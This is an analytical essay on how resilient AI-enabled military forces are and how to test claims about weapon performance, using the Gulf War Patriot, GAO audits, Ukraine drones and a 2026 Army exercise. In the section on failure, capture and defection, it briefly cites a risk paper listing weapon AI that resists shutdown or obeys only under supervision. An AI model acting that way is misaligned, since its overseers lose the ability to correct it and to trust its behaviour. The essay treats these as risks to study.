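# Strategic depth and resilience of AI-enabled military forces that could fail, be captured or defect

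## Strategic depth, resilience and the ways a machine force can be lost

A state that moves its fighting from people to machines has to decide what it will do if an enemy defeats those machines or switches them off. *What happens if the robot army is defeated?*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion article on American plans for an uncrewed front rank, raises the questions of whether the government would then surrender or send in people, and what those people would fight with. The second question is harder. The writer doubts that any armed service would pay for both a digital fleet and a non-digital one, so the soldiers of the second line may have to use vehicles that need the same networks as the machines that have just failed.

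In an AI-enabled military force, AI-based software does a substantial part of the sensing, deciding, steering or shooting. No state fights with machines alone, but several, including the United States, are moving that way. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the command is still a concept, and the budget and purchasing powers that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants for it may need new legislation. The Army also plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028.

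### Depth

Strategic depth originally meant the distance an enemy must travel from the front line to reach a country's capital, industry and most of its population. A country with great strategic depth can give up ground to gain time. Schadlow's *New Dimensions of Strategic Depth* begins with Napoleon, who took more than 400,000 men into Russia and brought back about 10,000.

The Soviet Union made the same trade in 1941 and 1942 while moving its factories east. Between June and December 1941 the Red Army retreated from occupied Poland to the outskirts of Moscow. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* counts 1,523 large defence enterprises among the thousands of organisations evacuated, mostly to the Urals, Western Siberia and Central Asia. The evacuation came in two waves, the first from late June to the end of 1941 and the second through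 the summer and autumn of 1942. Between 17 and 25 million people were also evacuated, but the records are too incomplete for a more precise figure. In 1942, when the fighting was most desperate, the Red Army was receiving combat aircraft at about twice the German rate.

Harrison points out in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* that total Soviet industrial output stayed below its prewar level until 1944, even though munitions production grew fast. The main reason was that Germany held so much of the country. Depth gave the state time to rebuild the part of the economy that the army could not do without, though it did not prevent the wider loss. Territory alone would have provided little more than a delay. The state could rebuild only because it had machine tools to move and workers to run them.

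In the wider sense that is more useful for a machine force, strategic depth is what a state can lose and still go on fighting, including territory, stocks, factories and trained people behind the front line. Distance now offers less protection than it did. Schadlow cites the Ukrainian operation that launched drones from cargo containers at strategic bombers deep inside Russia, the country with the most territorial depth. She extends depth to cyberspace, outer space and the defence industry, and warns that a single source of supply is an easy target.

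Others define strategic depth even more broadly. Daniel McCauley, a retired US Air Force pilot, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Depth Reimagined* (2025) that depth lets a state "absorb shocks, mobilize, and adapt before decisive outcomes occur". He divides it into geographic, temporal, cognitive, informational and institutional depth. This definition covers small countries such as Estonia, which has almost no room to retreat but keeps a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a store of state data outside its own territory. However, it also counts nearly every military virtue as depth. Good intelligence and quick-witted commanders help a state to win, but it can hardly lose them and carry on. McCauley also lists AI-enabled command networks as a future source of depth. They may become one, but they may also be the one thing an enemy has to break, and an assessor who has already counted them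 as depth will not look for that weakness.

### Resilience, and why it differs from strength

Resilience is the ability of a force to keep working after damage and to recover what it lost. The Dakota Digital Academy opinion essay *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* defines it more narrowly as the ability to sustain a cyberattack and then restore normal operations, and warns that recovery in combat may come too late. An office network behind secure walls can usually survive a breach because engineers correct the code and restore the data from a backup, but a ship that loses navigation or propulsion under fire may sink before the patch arrives.

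A force can be stronger than another and still be less resilient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that force A wins nine battles in ten when its machines work, but each battle carries a 5% chance of a fault that shuts down all its machines for the rest of the war. Force B wins seven in ten and has no such fault. A's chance of winning the first battle is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, compared with 70% for B. Over ten battles, however, A has only about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of avoiding the fault, so in roughly four wars out of ten it ends the war with no working machines. On average, A wins 6.9 of the ten battles and B wins 7.0.

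Now suppose that A's engineers can clear the fault before the next battle. A's average rises to 8.55 wins, entirely because it can recover, as it fights no better than before.

The American effort to set up the new command is called Project Agincourt. Vincent reports that Hegseth chose the name because an English army with longbows beat a larger French one at Agincourt in 1415. The name also illustrates this point, probably unintentionally, because France went on to win the war around 1453.

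### What the force consists of

A drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia illustrates what an AI-enabled weapon is made of and who it depends on. On 6 July 2026 about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the city, and one of them killed three people. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the wreckage, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation. The airframe was the platform, which carries everything else. Video cameras were the sensors. The model, the trained software that identifies what is in the images, had probably learned to recognise propane tanks. The computing came from an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a consumer minicomputer that sells from $249. Operators had launched the drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. The drones also depended on suppliers, willing or not. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia,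 though resellers trade in it.

These drones had no radio link to their operators, but most machines are linked by radio, satellite or fibre-optic cable, and whoever controls the link has power over the force. When SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February, Russia had to rely more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

Richer forces separate software from hardware more cleanly. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet that will fly alongside crewed fighters, has switched in mid-flight between autonomy programs from two different companies. The Air Force can therefore load new tactics as a software update without changing the aircraft. This is an advantage in a war where each side keeps adapting to the other, but it also gives an enemy a reason to attack the update.

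### How far forces are automated in 2026

Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* sorts weapons into three kinds. A remotely piloted weapon stays under a person's control, even if software helps to navigate. With AI decision support, software analyses images, follows targets or recommends an attack, and a person decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects a target and applies force without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons this way, and the definition in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is very similar.

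Soldiers and diplomats often describe a human as being in, on or out of the loop. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* explains that with a human in the loop, the system needs a person's authorisation to strike; with a human on the loop, a person watches and can override it; and with a human out of the loop, nobody authorises strikes or watches to override them. The article also argues that human authorisation can become nominal once targets arrive faster than any operator can review them.

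Many of the drones used in Ukraine fall between these categories. A person picks the target, and software steers the last seconds of the attack so that the drone still hits if jamming cuts the link. Both armies now do this routinely, and Ukraine's defence ministry claims that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026. AI-guided drones still seem to be only a small percentage of the millions that the two sides have used, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), which adds that no reliable count exists. Russia's V2U drone is at the most autonomous end of the range. Its configuration allows it to select and attack targets alone after launch, and examples that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer carried equipment for communicating with an operator. Chinese state television has shown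 one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified the claim.

Observers disagree about how to classify even the best-documented case, the Zaporizhzhia strike. An analyst whom the *New York Times* consulted called it fully autonomous targeting. Salon treats it as a less comprehensive form of autonomy, because people had selected the petrol station and software chose only the final aim point. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and diplomats will not settle it soon. In November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to work out an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

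For judging a force's staying power, the legal label matters less than what each machine needs from a person or a link to keep working. Jamming can stop a remotely controlled drone but not one that selects its own targets, though its owner cannot then call it back either. The two kinds can look identical from outside, with the same airframe, camera and computer, so an observer who counts an enemy's drones learns very little about which kind they are.

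### Failure, capture and defection

A machine force can lose machines to more than enemy fire, and the effect on the balance between the two sides depends on how it loses them.

A machine fails when it stops doing its job. The cause may be mundane, as in 2023, when an "electrical event" on an F-35 over South Carolina knocked out the radios, transponder, navigation system and helmet display together, and the pilot ejected. The cause may also lie in the model. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists accuracy that decays after deployment and systems that misapply their goals once the setting grows more complex. When a single cause makes many machines fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

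Capture means that an enemy gains possession or control of a machine, its software or its model. The Zaporizhzhia drones were a mild case, in which Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code that specified what to attack because the drones' computer modules were unencrypted. In severe cases, the enemy takes over working machines and uses them.

Part of a force defects when it acts against its lawful command, whether by refusing orders, serving another master or changing sides. A person, such as a programmer whose loyalties have shifted, can cause this, and in principle so can the software. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists among its risks an AI that resists shutdown and one that follows its instructions only under supervision. These are possible behaviours, not ones it records in actual weapons.

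In another invented case, two sides have 100 equal machines each. If twenty of one side's machines fail, it has 80 against the enemy's 100. If the enemy captures the twenty as wrecks, the count is the same, but the enemy may now know how the other 80 find their targets. If it captures them in working order and can run them, the count is 80 against 120. The count is the same if the twenty defect, and they may already be behind their original side's lines when they do. Refusal is deceptive because it leaves the same count as failure, 80 against 100, but engineers can repair a fault and trust the result, whereas twenty refusals cast doubt on every other machine with the same software.

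The Dakota Digital Academy essay goes too far in claiming that human treachery can never spread through a whole system. It cites the Afghan soldiers who turned on American troops in isolated attacks, but Russia's army collapsed across an entire front in 1917. The essay does seem right about the difference in speed and effort, since a mutiny has to win over a great many people, while a hostile command to networked machines may need to get through only once.

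### Two starting positions

One argument that machines add strategic depth is that they spare trained soldiers, who take far longer to replace. Ukraine's frontline units operate at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. In late 2025 Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while their operators stayed somewhere safe and crews reloaded the robots every 48 hours. Another argument is that machines can be cheap. One Ukrainian firm sells a target-lock module from $150 that bolts onto another maker's drone, and the American command includes "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" in its mission statement. But the Air Force's uncrewed jets have a target price near $30 million each, about a third of an F-35, and it wants only some 150 of them by the end of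 the decade.

Supporters also cite results, such as the estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. This is evidence of striking power, but it does not show how much of its drone force Ukraine could lose and still hold the line.

The opposing case is that machines remove depth because they share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, repeats an old argument that when computers all run one operating system, a single flaw reaches every copy. The paper is about civilian software, so extending the argument to weapons requires separate evidence. Responsible Statecraft is quick to extend it, arguing that any weapon on a network already contains the means of its remote defeat. A connection does give an enemy a way to attack, but whether the attack succeeds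 and how many machines it reaches depend on the design. The Dakota Digital Academy essay is more careful. It accepts the risk of automation where speed is critical, and recommends that the armed forces keep older, human-run systems and the skills to use them.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because one counts what a state saves when it loses machines one at a time and the other considers what happens when it loses them together. Which effect dominates will vary from force to force, partly for reasons outside the technology. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) expects organisation, culture and doctrine, as well as the technology itself, to shape AI's effect on the military balance.

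An assessor therefore first tests the claims of strength and looks for what the machines have in common. The assessor then estimates the likely losses to capture and disobedience, and the reserves that would remain. It makes sense to compare the force with its alternatives and choose safeguards only after these steps.

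## Turning a claim of military strength into a test

Most claims about a weapon or a force come from people who want others to buy it, fund it or fear it. Such claims may still be true, and a manufacturer usually knows its product better than any outsider. But an analyst with no stake in the answer should rewrite the claim in a form that evidence could prove wrong, and then look for that evidence. The procedure has six steps:

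1. Identify who makes the claim and what they gain from it. A manufacturer may gain a contract, an armed service a larger budget, and a government at war morale or foreign aid.
2. Restate the claim as a measurable effect against a named opponent in stated conditions. "Our drones beat tanks" might become "seven in ten of these drones stop a moving Russian tank at night while the enemy's jammers are on".
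3. Fix the denominator, the number that goes under the successes. It may count launches, engagements (targets at which a crew fired at least once) or all the targets that appeared.
4. Rank the evidence, from a vendor's demonstration up to a verified combat result.
5. Ask how the opponent will adapt after meeting the weapon a few times.
6. Compare the result with what the same money would buy in something simpler.

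The biggest problem in testing these claims is the denominator, the number of attempts against which successes are counted. Ukraine's defence ministry claims a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes, but unless it also gives the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether the guidance got better or the army launched ten times as many drones. In 2003 the US Army claimed a perfect intercept record for its Patriot missiles in Iraq. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who found 23 Iraqi launches and nine reported intercepts in the Army's own study. The record is perfect only if the count leaves out more than half of the launches. Counting all 23 would also be unfair, since one of the Iraqi missiles blew itself up and not every launch needed an intercept.

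The weakest evidence is a vendor's demonstration, because the seller chooses the target, the weather and the footage. A developer's test against the written specification is better, though the specification may omit what the enemy will do. An operational test is better still, because the weapon's ordinary users try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who wants to defeat it. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (Project On Government Oversight, 2025) explains that such a test shows whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specification. The strongest evidence is a combat result verified by someone with no stake in it. An unverified combat result can be weaker evidence than a good test, because instruments record what happens on a test range, but the record of a battle often comes only from tired witnesses.

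A weapon that passes every other step can still be a worse buy than a cheaper alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $200,000 missile hits 80% of its targets and a $20,000 drone hits 20%. Each hit then costs an average of $250,000 with the missile and $100,000 with the drone. The missile may still be the better buy if the target shoots back after the first miss or if the army has few launch crews, so the comparison has to include those conditions.

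### The Patriot in 1991

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile that the Army first built to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In early 1991 its crews became the first to use a ballistic missile defence in combat, defending Saudi Arabia and Israel against the Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud that Iraq had modified to fly about twice as far.

General Norman Schwarzkopf announced on 18 January 1991 that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud over Dhahran (Hildreth, 1992, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*). On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that Patriots had engaged 42 Scuds and intercepted 41. *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (Christian Science Monitor, 1992) quotes the speech and notes that Raytheon and the Army had both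 since lowered their claims substantially. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review that grew out of an American Physical Society panel, reports that the Army's claimed overall success rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992.

The Patriot programme office and Raytheon supplied these assessments. *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1992) reports that by April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 to help with the analysis. Nobody outside these two organisations scored the engagements, although it made sense to include the engineers who understood the system best.

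"Success" also covered more than a listener would expect. The project manager counted an engagement as successful if the Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or pushed it off course so that it landed outside the protected area, according to *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis's (1992) testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. This definition probably explains why the House committee gives the Army's final figure as 52% rather than 59%. Sullivan and colleagues list 22 destroyed warheads and four diverted or weakened ones among 44 engagements. Counting all 26 gives 59%, while counting only the destroyed warheads gives 50%.

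The score was calculated per engagement, so it didn't account for how many Patriots each one used. Crews fired 158 Patriots at 44 Scuds by the House committee's count, or about 3.6 per Scud. At least 45% of the Patriots went towards debris or false targets. The deputy project manager told GAO that the number of missiles was not relevant to effectiveness. Davis was right to disagree, because a battery that needs a dozen missiles per Scud will run out sooner than one that needs two.

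The evidence was poor. The Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would cause malfunctions. When a Patriot exploded near the point where its computer expected the target, the system registered a "probable kill", but the fuse could set off the Patriot's warhead at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to do damage. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer spent 24 days inspecting impact sites from about a third of the engagements there, often after somebody had filled in the craters and removed the debris. If nobody reported damage, the Army took this as proof that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead, although some units had not looked for damage and some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were duds. Davis found operators who reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional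 Research Service, thought that only one of the Army's claimed warhead kills had credible data behind it at every stage.

GAO then examined the engagements in which the Army had the most confidence, about 11 of the 44, or 25%. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for only about 9% of engagements (four of the 44). For the other 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9% is not a success rate, because the Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving proof. The report's subtitle states that conclusive data does not exist.

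Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went further and argued that the Patriot had almost completely failed. He first pointed out that ground damage in Israel had not fallen after the Patriots arrived, then studied television footage with his colleague George Lewis. A news camera takes 30 frames a second, and at the usual height of an intercept a Scud moved about 70 metres between frames, while a Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres to be lethal. The footage therefore cannot confirm a hit, but it can rule one out if the explosion is far enough away. Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when the Patriot appeared to explode at least three times as far from the Scud as the Scud travelled between frames. They scored 27 to 29 engagements and found no destroyed warheads.

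Experts whom GAO consulted rejected the method. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) lists their objections, including the slow frame rate, the lack of depth and the possibility that broadcasters had spliced the tapes. GAO did not conduct its own technical review of the videos. Sullivan and colleagues examined the method in detail and found most of the objections weak, although one of the six was not sure that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead. They also noticed that the dispute did not depend on fine measurement. Postol and Lewis count at least 26 failures, while the Army's 59% success rate allows only 18 in the whole war, so the two accounts conflict even if every engagement that the cameras missed was a success. *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War"* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999) answered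 the review in the same journal. Robert Stein was a Raytheon engineer, which is a reason to check his arguments but not to dismiss them.

The early claims that the Patriot was nearly perfect are certainly wrong, and even a 59% success rate is very hard to believe. A former Israeli defence minister and the wartime chief of staff both said that the Patriot intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The real number of kills was probably small, but nobody has shown that it was zero.

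### What a perfect test record proves

Hildreth repeats the Army's statement that the PAC-2, the version of the Patriot adapted to destroy missile warheads, passed every engineering test before the war. Perfect records are common in short series of tests and are weaker evidence than they seem.

If a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record still allows, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

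After 30 shots without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 9.5%, so an army that bought a thousand of these weapons could have about 95 that fail. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 shots without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure in 30 shots raises the bound to about 15%.

The rule also depends on the trials resembling the war. The Patriot's designers had prepared for Soviet missiles that flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second, but Iraq's Al-Hussein flew at 6,500 to 7,200. It also tended to break up as it re-entered the atmosphere, apparently because it was badly engineered. The pieces of tank and casing falling around the warhead were apparently unintended decoys, which the Patriot's radar could mistake for the warhead. Tests against the older missile would not have revealed this, however many the Patriot passed.

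The length of a trial can matter. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to track a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a software error that made the tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran, and this battery had been running for over 100 hours. Short tests would have missed the error however often the Army repeated them. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had indicated some loss of accuracy.

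AI makes the problem worse because a trained model can work very well on images like those it learned from but fail in fog. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the Pentagon's technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of maturity, for this reason. A system can reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want tests across many conditions, including deliberate attempts to fool the model, and expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties. Thirty flights past the same decoy in the same weather are closer to one trial than to thirty because they repeat the same conditions.

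An analyst should also ask how many trials there were in total. If a vendor shows only the 30 successes from a series of 40 trials, the 3/n rule does not apply and the failure rate is about 25%.

### What GAO found in the air campaign

The Patriot might have been a special case, since it was new to its task and the Army had rushed it to the Gulf. GAO later evaluated the aircraft and bombs used in the same war, using wartime data that the Pentagon and the manufacturers had also used.

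The F-117 was a stealth attack aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor reported that 80% of its bombs hit. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) puts the rate between 41 and 60%. Part of the gap comes from counting planned attacks instead of released bombs. The Independent, summarising GAO's findings, notes that F-117 pilots released a bomb in only about 75% of planned attacks, so even if 80% of the released bombs hit, only 60% of the planned attacks did. Much of the rest comes from weak evidence, since about a third of the reported hits lacked corroboration, according to The Spokesman-Review.

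The Pentagon also reported a 98% success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles, but that figure counted successful launches, not hits. The Pentagon and contractors had claimed that one laser-guided bomb was enough for one target. On average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target it destroyed.

GAO still called the F-117's rate "highly effective", and it was remarkable by the standards of earlier wars. But a planner who believed the claimed 80% would send too few aircraft. To expect 40 hits, he would plan 50 attacks, when he would need 67 at GAO's upper figure and 98 at its lower one.

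GAO also concluded, more controversially, that the war gave no grounds for calling expensive aircraft generally more capable than cheap ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* called the report terrible military advice, though the magazine belongs to an association that promotes air power. Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, argued more convincingly that the raw results were not a fair comparison because commanders had sent the advanced weapons against the toughest defences.

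His point also counts against one of the Air Force's favourite examples, the attack on Iraq's nuclear research centre near Baghdad, where F-117s are supposed to have succeeded after F-16s failed. The F-16s attacked in daylight with unguided bombs and the F-117s at night with guided ones, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in results was due to the aircraft rather than the bombs or the time of day.

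### How a force fights

Frostic's objection also points to a larger problem. Even a well-tested hit rate applies only to a weapon used in a particular way against a particular enemy, but states go to war with whole forces. Net assessment compares two sides' forces by how each would fight, adapt and sustain itself, as well as by what each owns. The Pentagon opened an office for this work in 1973, and Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. Hegseth ordered it closed in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it in another form.

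A net assessor begins with a specific contest, such as an invasion of an island, and asks which parts of each force could reach the fight, how long they could keep fighting and what each commander would do after a setback. A side with 10,000 drones and trained crews for 2,000 may be weaker than one with 4,000 drones and a crew for each. Simple inventories don't show this, and neither do many published comparisons of military power.

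The American political scientist Stephen Biddle makes the best-known argument for studying how armies fight. In *Military Power* (2004) he describes a "modern system" of tactics that armies had worked out by 1918, after artillery and machine guns made it suicidal to advance in the open. Soldiers spread out, hide, move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and hold reserves far enough back to meet a breakthrough. Biddle argues that new weapons mostly kill troops who do this badly. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, for instance, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans and control of the air, but they bunched together, met a deep defence and failed to break through.

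In 1996, Biddle had made a similar argument about the Gulf War. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, which many people took as proof of what technology could do. He thought the technology was so deadly because Iraqi troops built poor positions and posted few sentries, and that a more skilful enemy with the same equipment would have inflicted much heavier losses.

The main objection is that technology can destroy the conditions that skill depends on. Spreading out and hiding works only while the enemy cannot see everything, and cheap drones with heat-sensing cameras now watch much of the front in Ukraine. If an enemy can find and hit even two well-hidden soldiers, better tactics may reduce losses without changing the result. Skill is also hard to judge in advance. An analyst can count tanks before a war but usually learns how skilful an army is only by watching it fight, so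 it is tempting to call the winner skilful afterwards.

Biddle's argument still holds in a weaker form. Drones have forced troops to spread out and dig in even more, and units that do this badly still die faster. In an AI-enabled force, some of the skill is in the software, which may choose a route or decide when to attack. The assessor therefore has to test how the force behaves against an enemy who fights back, and cannot rely on the machines' specifications.

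### When the enemy looks too strong

Governments overstate their enemies' strength as well as their own. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. By August 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency on the "missile gap" this would create.

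Almost everyone who spoke about the missile gap had something to gain from it. The US Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and tended to give the highest estimates. The Democrats wanted to show that President Eisenhower had neglected defence. Nikita Khrushchev wanted the West to be afraid, and boasted that Soviet factories were turning out rockets like sausages. Because both the Americans and their Soviet rivals made the same claim, it looked better supported than it was.

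The estimates were of how many missiles Soviet factories could build if they hurried, but many people repeated them as counts of existing missiles. Eisenhower had better evidence from spy planes, but the flights had covered only part of the country, and he kept them secret. American satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, far fewer than the United States had, but Kennedy still expanded the American missile force.

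It is easy to make the same error with claims about enemy robots. When Chinese state television shows one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, China looks strong, which benefits both the Chinese government and any American programme that needs a rival to justify its budget.

Claims of weakness need the same treatment. They may come from a rival service, a seller of jammers or an enemy who hopes to discourage a programme. "Jamming defeats drones" is too vague to test until someone specifies the drone, the jammer and the distance, and it is false for a drone that needs no radio link. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* reports that in Syria, Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it moved. This is good evidence about that vehicle at that time, but weak evidence about a vehicle with different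 cameras and software several years later. Sullivan and colleagues thought the Patriot had performed very poorly, but they refused to extend that verdict to versions the Army had since modified.

### Who does the testing

Sullivan and colleagues concluded from the Patriot affair that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should never be the only ones to study its performance. Even honest people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in a weapon's favour when they have spent years working on it and their careers often depend on it.

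Congress had already acted on this worry in 1983, when it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of major American weapons. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, as MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* explains, so the director does not owe the post to any of the armed services. The services still run most of the tests, but the office checks their plans and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress.

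On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work there that slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said the cuts would save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025). He named Carroll Quade, formerly the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run the office, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Quade was to end any work that the law did not require.

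Tests need to be faster, because drone software at the front in Ukraine may change within weeks and a report that arrives a year later describes an outdated weapon. But it is hard to see how an office with fewer people would test faster. Project On Government Oversight calculates that the order removed more than half of the staff, and notes that it also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. In a letter published in June, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Hegseth to reverse the decision, which she said would cost lives (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In October she and Representative Donald Norcross called the weakening of the office "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

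Their warnings were predictions from political opponents of the administration, so they deserved the same scrutiny as Hegseth's. GAO has since reviewed the office and found that the changes reduced its capacity to oversee the tests of 173 weapon systems. The office lost many of the officials who assessed individual programmes. With 30 civilian posts, there are almost six systems for each civilian, even if they all do nothing else. The dispute continued in August 2026, when the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) issued a letter about GAO's review.

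Outside analysts will therefore have to judge many of the Pentagon's new autonomous weapons with fewer independent test results than they would have had a few years ago. They should put less trust in a claim that has been tested only by the people who built or bought the weapon.

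## What tests and combat show about AI-enabled weapons

Most of the public evidence about AI-enabled weapons comes from exercises, the war in Ukraine and government audits. Auditors usually check whether the people responsible for a weapon have measured its performance, and rarely measure it themselves.

### A desert exercise

From 20 to 29 July 2026 the US Army ran Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, a statement from the US military's media service, calls it the largest in its series, with about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. Its main purpose was to test Next Generation Command and Control, a network that collects a division's data and uses AI to help commanders decide faster. The opponent was an Army unit that specialises in playing the enemy,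 and according to Sky News Arabia it played the Chinese army. The Army issued the statement on 24 July, during the exercise, so it gives the aims but no results.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that much of the new equipment had struggled. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying that report, describes a simulated battle in which about 9,700 soldiers fought around the clock for ten days in temperatures near 43°C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and would not recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett's drone, made by the American company Anduril, was supposed to keep circling overhead, but the heat forced it to land. It also lost its signal behind mountain peaks, and Bennett said a gust of wind could throw it against a hillside.

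Another crew waited a long time for its batteries to charge and then needed ten more minutes to launch a drone. Ukrainian soldiers launch a drone of similar size in under a minute. The founder of the drone's manufacturer replied that it normally takes off within three minutes, that untrained soldiers or another firm's radio can cause delays, and that these drones were more than three years old and probably had worn batteries. These explanations may all be true, but an army at war would also have untrained soldiers and old batteries.

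The soldiers flew the drones for only half their maximum endurance to save power and avoid losing any. A drone that can stay up for two hours needs 12 flights to watch a road for a day, but 24 if it lands after one hour, and the crew has twice as many batteries to charge. An analyst who calculates coverage from the advertised endurance would expect twice as much per flight as these soldiers got.

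Some of the equipment worked. For the first time in 19 years of service, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott could radio an operations centre on the far side of the base without first putting up a bulky mast. New data-sharing software cut by two thirds the time he needed to plan a mission and pass on the orders. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* adds that a Shadow, an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, kept its link while the opposing force tried to jam it. It also cites a peak temperature of 50.5°C from The Telegraph, well above the Journal's figure, perhaps because the reporters were there on different days.

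Nobody has published how many drones flew or how many failed, so the exercise's failure rate is unknown. The exercise is also weak evidence about AI. The drones that flew at half endurance had no AI assistance and could not fly fully autonomously, although AI-enabled weapons also need the batteries, cooling and radio links that failed. The report that planning took a third of the time is based on one officer's experience, and the faster plans may be better or worse than the old ones. The Journal reported that AI tools have greatly sped up intelligence analysis and the choice of targets, but it was writing about American forces in general.

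The Army can reasonably reply that the exercise served its purpose. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said one purpose was to check what vendors had told him. Anduril had already tested its drone in hot and cold conditions, but it still overheated when soldiers used it in the desert. The company says it now prioritizes performance in extreme conditions. An exercise is a low-risk way to learn about a fault, provided the Army waits for the repair before it relies on the drone.

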